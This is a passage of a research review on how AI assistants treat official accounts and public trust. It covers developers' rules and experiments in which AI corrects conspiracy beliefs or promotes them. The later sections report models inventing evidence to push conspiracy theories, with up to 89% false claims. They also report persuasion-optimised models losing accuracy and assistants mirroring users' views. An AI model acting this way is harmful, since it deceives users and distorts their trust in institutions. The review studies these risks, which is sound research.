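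Users seem to like being validated. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort reality got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings could therefore reward validation, but Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic had trained to predict good answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged this sort of behaviour.

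### Asking whether an agency is reliable

Some users directly ask whether they should trust an agency. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 public threads involving Grok on X from March to October 2025. Vaccine safety was among the ten most common topics, and users often asked Grok to settle political arguments.

In one thread, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a preservative used in some vaccines, and Grok cited data from the CDC. When the user then asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok replied that the agency had a strong record of data-based guidance but was "not flawless", and that poor communication during COVID had reduced some people's trust in it.

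This is much better than an insinuating hedge because Grok named a strength and a specific failing. But the user needed to know whether the CDC's data on thimerosal were sound, and inconsistent messages during a pandemic are weak evidence about that. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", would have helped. Grok also treated people's loss of trust as evidence against the agency's reliability, although people can lose trust in a reliable agency.

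In another thread, a user asked Grok how two people whose accounts X had restricted in Turkey had threatened national security. Grok replied that the authorities "claimed" the pair's calls for a boycott had incited hatred, and that X contested the restrictions as possibly political. That may be a fair account of the dispute, but Grok runs on X, which was a party to it. An audit should therefore check whether Grok treats official claims against X more sceptically than other official claims.

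The two threads are examples, so they cannot show how often Grok answers in these ways. People who didn't ask the question also see Grok's replies, which averaged 39 likes each, compared with 55 for replies written by people.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have written rules for how assistants should handle many disputed claims. In its public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks its models to be objective by default and to describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those that reliable sources support. It also asks them not to change their stance merely to agree with a user. Users or the businesses that build on the model can override some of the rulebook's rules but not others.

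According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like "Why does the bureau fake its figures?", because an assistant that starts by explaining the bureau's motives has already accepted the accusation.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how increasingly capable AI should behave. Publishing the Model Spec also lets outsiders compare its rules with what the models do. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses for this comparison.

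The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI's research on political bias never defines "bias". OpenAI instead measures behaviours such as expressing personal opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. These are worth measuring, but an assistant could avoid all of them and still misjudge how reliable the bureau is.

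In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. Anthropic justifies this reticence by comparing Claude to a judge or civil servant, who has to serve people of every political view. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer. It should also be willing to disagree with experts.

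These instructions rule out both reflexive deference and false balance. But Claude must still decide which questions are genuinely contested, and it could treat an inflation figure with one loud critic as either contested or settled. Claude's uneven refusals on abortion also suggest that balance is hard to achieve in practice.

xAI has given Grok more pointed instructions about sources. In the spring of 2025, xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or the media. Fortune (2025) reported that by July the instructions also told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

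The earlier instruction is sound if Grok takes it literally, because it warns against automatic deference. The later one tells Grok to presume bias based on where a view was published, which comes close to requiring automatic scepticism. It could lead Grok to discount a newspaper column that defended the bureau's price data with good evidence, though it would not apply to the data itself.

When users asked Grok for its views on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for the opinions of its owner, xAI founder Elon Musk. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI then told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

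xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the openness but found that it was incomplete. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a set of instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. That line was missing from the published history. Willison suggested that xAI should update the public copy automatically whenever it changes the real one.

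### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memo M-26-04, to write two principles into their contracts for language models. The principles come from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The first, truth-seeking, is that models should prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers.

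The order's stated reason for this approach is that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to the public, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma.

Neither principle requires a model to accept an agency's account, and the first would allow it to criticise a wrong figure. But the customer also publishes the figures. A company that wants to keep its federal contracts might therefore prefer that its model attribute a doubtful official figure to the agency rather than call it wrong, even if nobody has asked for that.

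### Where the rules conflict

When the evidence clearly supports the bureau's 3%, all of these rules allow an assistant to endorse the figure and give reasons. When the evidence is patchy, the rules lead to different answers. A model following OpenAI's rules would probably describe both sides and give more weight to the better source. Claude would first have to decide whether the dispute is genuine. Grok, under its 2025 instructions, would give less weight to press commentary on either side. Under the federal principles, a model should acknowledge the uncertainty, but the developer may worry about which answer its customer will call partisan.

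Developers' published rules mostly do not address mirroring. Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's published account of political even-handedness covers how to treat users whose politics the model has inferred. OpenAI tests its models on about 500 questions written with five different political slants, and Anthropic uses paired requests for opposing positions. Both tests use single messages, so neither would catch a model that adapts to a user over a long conversation.

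Users also cannot tell when an assistant adjusts its answers to their views, because each user sees only their own answers. A sceptic who is told that the vaccine data are doubtful cannot know that a believer was told the opposite. Timoneda therefore suggests that developers publish, for each new model, how often it answers different kinds of user and how much its position changes with their views. For disputed official claims, they could also report how often each group receives an endorsement, a hedge or a refusal, both when the official figure is right and when it is wrong.

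## Experiments in which an AI defends official accounts

In most experiments where an AI defends an official account, researchers instruct it to argue someone out of a false or unsupported belief. They usually measure whether this corrective conversation weakened the belief, and rarely measure trust in the institution involved. The most direct evidence on trust comes from two experiments that Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran within days of two political shootings.

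### Two shootings and their official explanations

In July 2024, a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania. In September 2025, another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Conspiracy theories spread quickly after both shootings. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

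The researchers surveyed US adults 3 to 11 days after the first shooting and 6 to 8 days after the second. Participants explained in their own words what they thought had happened. An AI condensed each explanation into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They also rated their belief that there was a cover-up, their belief that hidden factors lay behind the shooting, and their trust in the official explanation. The analysis covers the 472 people in the Trump study and the 1,042 in the Kirk study whose answers suggested at least some belief in a conspiracy.

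A computer randomly assigned about half the participants to exchange at least five messages with Google's Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the shooting. About a quarter read a fact sheet instead, and the rest chatted with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The table shows the effect of the corrective conversation in points out of 100, with "n.s." marking differences that were not statistically significant:

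| Measure | Trump study, against irrelevant chat | Trump study, against fact sheet | Kirk study, against irrelevant chat | Kirk study, against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up | −7.0 | −3.2 (n.s.) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) | +5.1 | +2.2 (n.s.) |

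An average of seven minutes of conversation weakened belief in the conspiracy theories by about 7 points in both studies. In the Kirk study, it also raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the irrelevant chat (d = 0.19), or about half a step on the ten-point scale participants used. The effect on trust remained after the researchers accounted for unequal drop-out.

The conversation was clearly better than the fact sheet at weakening belief in conspiracy theories, but not clearly better at raising trust. Subtracting one column from the other suggests that the Kirk fact sheet alone raised trust by about 2.9 points, more than half of what the conversation achieved, but reduced participants' belief in their own theories by only about 1 point. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a police department might get much of the same gain in trust in its account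 from a clear page of facts.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that trust did not rise significantly in the Trump study because there was hardly any official explanation to trust. The authorities had admitted that security failed but did not know the gunman's motive. This is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference between the studies. The Trump study was less than half the size of the Kirk study, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect on trust ran from −1.6 to 6.5 points, which includes the 5.1-point rise found in the Kirk study.

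The question about the official explanation is also hard to interpret in the Kirk study, because officials had made several claims. The police had named a suspect and described the evidence against him. Utah's governor had said that the suspect held a leftist ideology, a claim that Gemini's instructions described as uncertain. A participant could reasonably have finished the conversation with more trust in the police's account of the shooting and less in the governor's account of the motive, and a single rating cannot separate these two changes.

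In 34 conversations, the AI that researchers had set up to defend the official account wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk. The killing happened after the model's training ended, and the model sometimes made this error even though its instructions described the event in detail. Only seven of these conversations involved people in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changed the immediate results.

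### How the AI argued when little was known

The researchers gave Gemini lists of confirmed facts about the Trump shooting, claims that investigators or journalists had refuted, and open questions, such as the gunman's motive. Gemini had no other information about the event. In the Kirk study, it could also search the web to verify facts.

To see how the AI used this material, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label the persuasive strategies in each of its sentences. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters on about 92% of the labels. The researchers then compared the conversations with earlier ones about long-established conspiracy theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower. More of the AI's sentences stressed how much remained unknown (7.2 points higher), stressed relying on credible sources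 (6.2 points higher) or asked questions that invited the user to reflect (5.2 points higher), such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the AI argued much as it had about older theories, though it said more about the harm that conspiracy theories cause.

Emphasising what is unknown can improve a user's judgement whichever side is right, because it also applies to officials who claim too much. Advice to rely on credible sources helps only if those sources are reliable. The instructions for the Trump study told the model that official sources and reputable news outlets provide reliable information. That was reasonable for this event, but a user who adopted it as a general rule would be learning to defer to those sources. The researchers did not vary the strategies, so we don't know which of them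 changed people's minds.

### Effects on beliefs about later events

Two months after the first Trump shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second attempt. People who had been through the corrective conversation had about half the odds of expecting that the truth would stay hidden from most people, and about half the odds of expecting that only a powerful few would ever know it. The researchers had not registered this study in advance, which leaves more room for a chance finding.

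The larger, preregistered follow-up to the Kirk study found less of an effect. A gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan about two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, and 872 participants answered questions about it in October. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a combined score for cover-up beliefs, hidden factors and trust in the official explanation of the attack. It did reduce agreement with general conspiracy theories, such as the claim that governments secretly commit terrorism against their own citizens, by 3.3 points. But this effect shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. A persistence analysis suggested that 12% of the change in beliefs about Kirk carried over to the church attack, though this is not a causal estimate.

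Both follow-ups had questions about new events instead of the original shootings, so it is unknown whether the 5-point gain in trust lasted even a week.

### Why corrective conversations work

The assassination studies built on experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI, and their belief fell by an unusually large amount (d = 0.79 and 1.15). The effect persisted two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that facts would hardly change them.

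There were several possible explanations. The AI might simply have had better evidence than anyone the believers had argued with before. People might have deferred to it because they thought a machine was neutral, or they might have relaxed because it was patient and polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

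| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
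| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message written for the participant | 11.8 |
| Chat about something irrelevant | 1.4 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the evidence greatly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

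The other features may still matter a little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it could easily have missed a drop in the AI's persuasiveness of 2 or 3 points caused by a warning. Removing the evidence also removed citations and precise detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

Trust in the AI made the conversations more effective but was not essential. In pooled data from three experiments with 2,594 participants, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect grew by about 2 points with each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Among people with low trust in AI, the conversation reduced belief by nearly 11 points more than an irrelevant chat did. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the role of trust by changing what people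 thought of the AI. Their 2,144 participants talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party weakened the correction by 28%.

These results are encouraging if assistants are meant to improve people's judgement, because evidence can support a true account better than a false one, while politeness works equally well for both. But participants may also have deferred to authority to some extent. Costello, Pennycook and Rand analysed what the AI wrote and found that belief fell further in conversations that relied more on factual rebuttal and in those that cited more experts and credible sources. The two associations did not differ significantly in strength.

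The AI's evidence often depends on the authority of its source. To rebut theories about the collapse of the World Trade Center, for example, the AI cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, for the temperature the steel had reached. Users cannot measure that temperature themselves, so they have to trust the agency to accept the argument. The experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories, but not trust in the agencies whose data the AI used to refute them.

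### Arguing that federal agencies perform well

*Large language models and conversational counter-arguments to anti-public sector bias* deals with opinions of government as a whole, rather than a conspiracy theory about one event such as a shooting. In two preregistered experiments, an AI tried to persuade people that US federal agencies generally perform quite well. It argued in one of seven styles, including aggressive, didactic and sycophantic ones, and some styles worked better than others.

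A third experiment tested whether people find an AI more credible when it panders to their opinion of the public sector than when it challenges that opinion. The paper concludes that there "may be a dark side" to this kind of persuasion. If people do find a pandering AI more credible, those with the lowest opinion of government would be the most likely to dismiss an assistant that defended it.

The paper's title treats low opinions of the public sector as a bias, but whether those opinions are biased depends on how well the agencies perform. Nobody can mark "federal agencies perform well" as accurate or inaccurate without deciding which agencies to include and what performing well means. If a conversation raises a user's opinion of every agency by 5 points, it corrects an error about an agency that pays benefits on time but creates one about an agency that loses a third of its applications.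 A better test would have users rate both agencies before and after the conversation, to see whether the gap between the ratings widened.

### AI-written articles about election rumours

An AI can also defend an official account before people hear the accusation, which psychologists call prebunking. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 4,293 registered voters in August 2024, three months before the US presidential election.

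The researchers assigned each voter one of five rumours, for example that hackers had broken into voting technology. Half of the voters first read a short rebuttal of the rumour by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude based its rebuttals on a page about election rumours from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems. The other half instead read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

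Voters rated their belief in the rumour and their confidence that ballots would be counted accurately across the country, both from 0 to 10:

| | Before | After both articles |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour, with the rebuttal | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Belief in the rumour, without it | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Confidence in the national count, with the rebuttal | 6.69 | 6.52 |
| Confidence in the national count, without it | 6.62 | 6.25 |

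The rebuttal cancelled out the Breitbart article's effect on belief in the rumour, but it offset only about half of the damage to confidence in the election. The paper describes this as an increase in confidence, which is true relative to the other group, by about 0.19 points. However, average confidence fell from start to finish in both groups, including the one that read the rebuttal.

A week later, the effect on belief in the rumour was smaller but still significant, while the effect on confidence in the election was no longer significant. Linegar and colleagues had expected both to last. They note that fact-checks written by people have also failed to raise confidence in elections for long, and suggest that facts can convince people a specific rumour is false without changing their general suspicion of elections.

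The results were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Articles that no human had reviewed worked about as well as articles generated from a prompt that people had refined, so an election office could respond to new rumours quickly. But it would need reliable information to give the AI, and CISA has since taken down the page that Claude used.

Some rumours also involve a real error by officials. One of the Breitbart articles concerned voting software in Michigan, where Antrim County's first unofficial results in 2020 wrongly put Joe Biden ahead. The mistake occurred because some of the machines had not been updated. Officials corrected it, and a hand count later confirmed that Trump had won the county. A good rebuttal would admit the error and explain how officials caught it. This might lower a reader's opinion of the county clerk while raising their confidence in the safeguards.

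### Chatbots and official vaccine pages

Researchers have tested whether a chatbot defends official health advice better than health agencies' own pages do. The trial by Sehgal and colleagues included 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain with a child who was eligible for the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers, but who had not received it as far as the parents knew. Before the session, parents on average put the chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

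The chatbot had some advantages over the official government pages. The researchers told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and in its usual style it wrote an average of 821 words, compared with 589 to 680 on the official pages. Even so, the official pages did at least as well. They raised intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for the chatbot in its usual style and 0.33 for a shorter, more conversational version. Only the official pages' effect lasted to 45 days, and by then it was modest. Neither the official pages nor either version of the chatbot led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated.

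The trial may overstate how well the official pages work, because parents had to spend at least three minutes on them. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal says it is unclear whether hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on a CDC page. If most would close it after a few seconds but would stay to argue with a chatbot, the chatbot could do more good in practice.

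A larger trial reached a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Compared with an irrelevant chat, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points out of 100 and daughters by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, which was not significantly different from the AI. The AI produced more changes of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. Another AI model checked all 15,559 claims the AI had made and judged 0.4% of them medically inaccurate.

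### Intention to vaccinate is not trust

Neither trial shows whether trust in health agencies changed. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents beforehand how much they trusted public health institutions, but did not measure that trust afterwards. Even if a chatbot and the CDC's brochure changed parents' intentions equally, they could affect trust differently. A parent persuaded by the brochure has relied on the CDC, while one persuaded by the chatbot may think no better of the CDC than before.

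In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial in China, 49.1% of parents with access to a vaccine chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine within two weeks, compared with 17.6% of the others. Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it, and the difference between the groups was not significant. A study that measured only willingness would therefore have found no significant effect. Consulting a health professional is arguably better evidence of well-placed trust than stated willingness, because these parents took their questions to someone who could answer them.

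A chatbot that carries an institution's name might affect trust more directly. In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) analysed a survey of 416 Americans who had used Florence, the World Health Organization's chatbot. Those who found Florence competent and caring also tended to think that the organization listens to the public. But people who already liked the organization may have rated its chatbot more favourably. The survey measured everything in one session in 2023, with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Florence changed anyone's opinion of the organization.

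### From a corrected belief to restored trust

It is tempting to assume that when an AI talks someone out of a false accusation against an institution, their trust in the institution recovers. The studies that measured both give this only partial support:

| Study | Change in the false or unsupported belief | Change in trust or confidence | Later result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting | −7.0 out of 100 | +2.4 out of 100 (n.s.) | Not measured |
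| Kirk killing | −7.5 out of 100 | +5.1 out of 100 | Not measured |
| Election rumours | About −0.5 out of 10 | +0.19 out of 10 | Not significant after a week |

These figures compare the AI with an irrelevant chat or article. In all three studies, trust changed less than belief. One likely reason is that trust usually depends on more than one belief. Someone who distrusts an election office may have heard about dead voters, late ballots and a rude official, and correcting the first does not address the other two. The averages cannot show whether the people who gave up a rumour were the ones who gained trust.

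A correct account can give people a reason to trust an institution less. In the Trump study, the AI's instructions mentioned that the authorities had failed to secure the rooftop from which the gunman fired, and that the Secret Service and local police had coordinated poorly. A participant who stopped believing that the government staged the shooting, but learned that the Secret Service had left a rooftop unguarded, would have good reason to think the government honest but less competent. The ratings of competence, honesty and good intent described earlier could detect this change.

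### Almost every official account in these studies was right

The researchers nearly always chose cases in which the evidence favoured the official account. That makes ethical sense, because few would want to persuade parents to follow bad medical advice. The studies therefore show whether an AI can raise acceptance of accurate official statements, but not whether it would also raise acceptance of inaccurate ones.

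The user in the earlier example accepts 70% of accurate official statements and 50% of inaccurate ones, for a d′ of 0.52. If an AI raises acceptance of accurate statements to 80% and of inaccurate ones to 62%, d′ is 0.54, so the user has become more trusting but hardly any better at telling the two apart. If an AI raises acceptance of accurate statements to 80% but cuts acceptance of inaccurate ones to 40%, d′ roughly doubles to 1.09. An experiment that used only accurate statements would show the same 10-point gain for both AIs.

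The gap matters most for breaking news, where early official accounts are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, officials first said that a school police officer had confronted him outside the building. They withdrew that claim two days later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave their AI facts from major news organisations in the days after each shooting. An AI briefed in the same way on Uvalde could have talked people out of correct suspicions about the official account during those two days.

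Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, and hope their method would fail in such cases if evidence of the conspiracy was available. The finding that evidence drives the effect somewhat supports that hope. But other experiments have found that an AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories, so a weak case can still persuade people.

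Researchers could safely test the effect of an AI defending official accounts by including statements that were later withdrawn. Each participant would discuss either a withdrawn statement or one that had held up, without knowing which, with an AI given only information that was public at the time. Before participants left, the researchers would tell them which statements were wrong. If trust rose only for the statements that held up, the AI would have helped people judge the evidence, whereas an equal rise for both kinds would mean it had taught deference.

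## Experiments in which an AI misleads or argues against official accounts

An AI that can talk people out of a false accusation against the government may also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. The studies started with people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory, whereas corrective conversations usually start with people who already believe one.

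### The same AI arguing for and against a theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a faked moon landing or government involvement in the September 11 attacks, and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. Starting with undecided people makes the two directions comparable, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. But the results cannot show whether an AI could persuade someone who firmly trusts the official account. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

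Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, which tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study, so arguing for the truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average.

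Because no control group went without a persuasive conversation, the gap between the two groups, about 26 points in Study 1, is more reliable than the change in either group alone.

Arguing for the truth did produce very large changes more often. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. On the reasoning questions used by Jones and colleagues, advisers also did better when they argued for the right answer, but only with students who were already very confident in their own answers.

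Participants also liked the misleading AI slightly more. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. The first group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative, but rated it as no more or less biased. The difference in trust was similar in Study 2 but not quite significant. One likely reason is that participants found their theories partly credible, so an AI that argued against them was contradicting something they already suspected. A developer relying on user ratings would not have noticed that one of these AIs was misleading people.

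### Why conspiracy belief is only an indirect sign of distrust

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted any public institution. The closest measure, used in the first three studies, was a general conspiracy scale covering theories the conversation had not discussed. Belief in these other theories rose when the AI argued for the participant's theory and fell when it argued against it, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

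This spillover is related to institutional trust but is not the same as a change in it. In Belgian and French surveys reported in *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic*, people who were more inclined to suspect conspiracies trusted political institutions less, with correlations of −0.57 and −0.58. Correlations of that size account for only about a third of the differences in trust between people. The correlations were weaker for medical and scientific institutions (−0.43 and −0.39) and close to zero for medical staff.

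The relationship between conspiracy mentality and trust also varies between studies. *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, which covers three countries, reports correlations of −0.34 for political institutions, −0.20 for legal ones and almost zero for scientific ones. A researcher who used a conspiracy scale to estimate trust in a health agency could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the sample.

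People can also distrust an institution without suspecting a plot. Someone might think the statistics bureau is honest but too short of staff to do its job well, and a conspiracy scale would not detect that distrust. A person may also believe a conspiracy theory about a drug company or a foreign government and still trust their local election office.

It is also uncertain whether conspiracy beliefs reduce trust or low trust leads to conspiracy beliefs. Thielmann, in *(Dis)Trust, Conspiracy Beliefs, and Populism*, argues that declining political trust makes people more receptive to conspiracy beliefs. If so, a conversation could add a belief without changing the person's underlying distrust. Distrust may also not be the only cause. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues, in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations*, surveyed 925 people three times and linked conspiracy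 beliefs to either distrust of institutions or a sense of financial insecurity.

A conspiracy scale could underestimate how much an AI damages trust in institutions. *Validity testing of the conspiratorial thinking and anti-expert sentiment scales* cites evidence that encountering a conspiracy claim lowers trust in government institutions, including ones unrelated to the claim. An AI that argued for a theory might therefore reduce trust even among people who never came to believe it. Studies would need to ask about trust directly, both in the accused institution and in an unrelated one, to detect this effect.

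### Many claims, some of them false

The experiments with corrective conversations found that evidence produced most of the effect. An AI arguing for a false theory can use the same method, because the listener has little chance to check what it presents as evidence. In Study 1, the AI made an average of 12.9 specific, checkable claims about the participant's theory, and the typical conversation lasted 5.2 minutes, which works out to roughly one claim every 24 seconds.

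In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues and gave them different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's morals. The most effective strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

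The strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more people. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

But as the models became more persuasive, they often became less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

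Hackenburg and colleagues then optimised some models directly for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. Among the open models tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked the models to lie.

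The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive. It may therefore be possible for an AI to be both persuasive and accurate. Another training method, which had the models imitate successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion.

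These experiments concerned political opinions, where neither side is simply right, but the mechanism would apply equally to an argument that the statistics bureau falsifies its figures. A user who heard a dozen specific criticisms of its price survey in five minutes would probably doubt the survey afterward, even if four of them were invented.

### What happens when the AI has to be accurate

In Study 3, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whether it was arguing for or against conspiracy theories. It reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, roughly a third of the earlier effect.

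The instruction worked in two ways. The AI did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as in Study 2. The share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%.

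The remaining effect is harder to prevent because an AI can mislead people with true statements. For example, it could tell a user that the Bureau of Labor Statistics overstated US job growth for May and June 2025 by 258,000, and that the president called the figures rigged. Both are true, but together they suggest fraud unless the AI adds that such revisions are routine. An instruction that applies to each claim separately would allow both.

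The instruction also depends on the model having accurate information about the topic. That was a reasonable assumption for the moon landing, but models have much less information about an event from last week. The researchers used another AI with web search to score accuracy. That AI may have relied partly on official sources, which would be a problem in a study of disputed official figures.

Anyone who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out, so it matters what models do without it. Study 4 tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The researchers told them to promote the theory and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence:

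| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined in another 15.6%, so people who were supposed to hear a case for the theory ended up believing it less. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but ordinary safeguards did not ensure that the other three did. Of those three, Claude changed belief the most and made by far the fewest false claims, which fits the finding that false claims are not what makes an AI persuasive.

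Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard the case against their theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If they behave the same way outside the experiment, an AI that spreads distrust of an institution may change more minds than public discussion suggests.

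### A correction straight afterwards

For ethical reasons, the researchers then told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and had a second AI rebut the false claims in the first conversation. After this correction, belief in Study 1 fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour started at 49 out of 100. It rose to 99 after GPT-4o endorsed the theory with invented evidence, and dropped to 10 after the correction.

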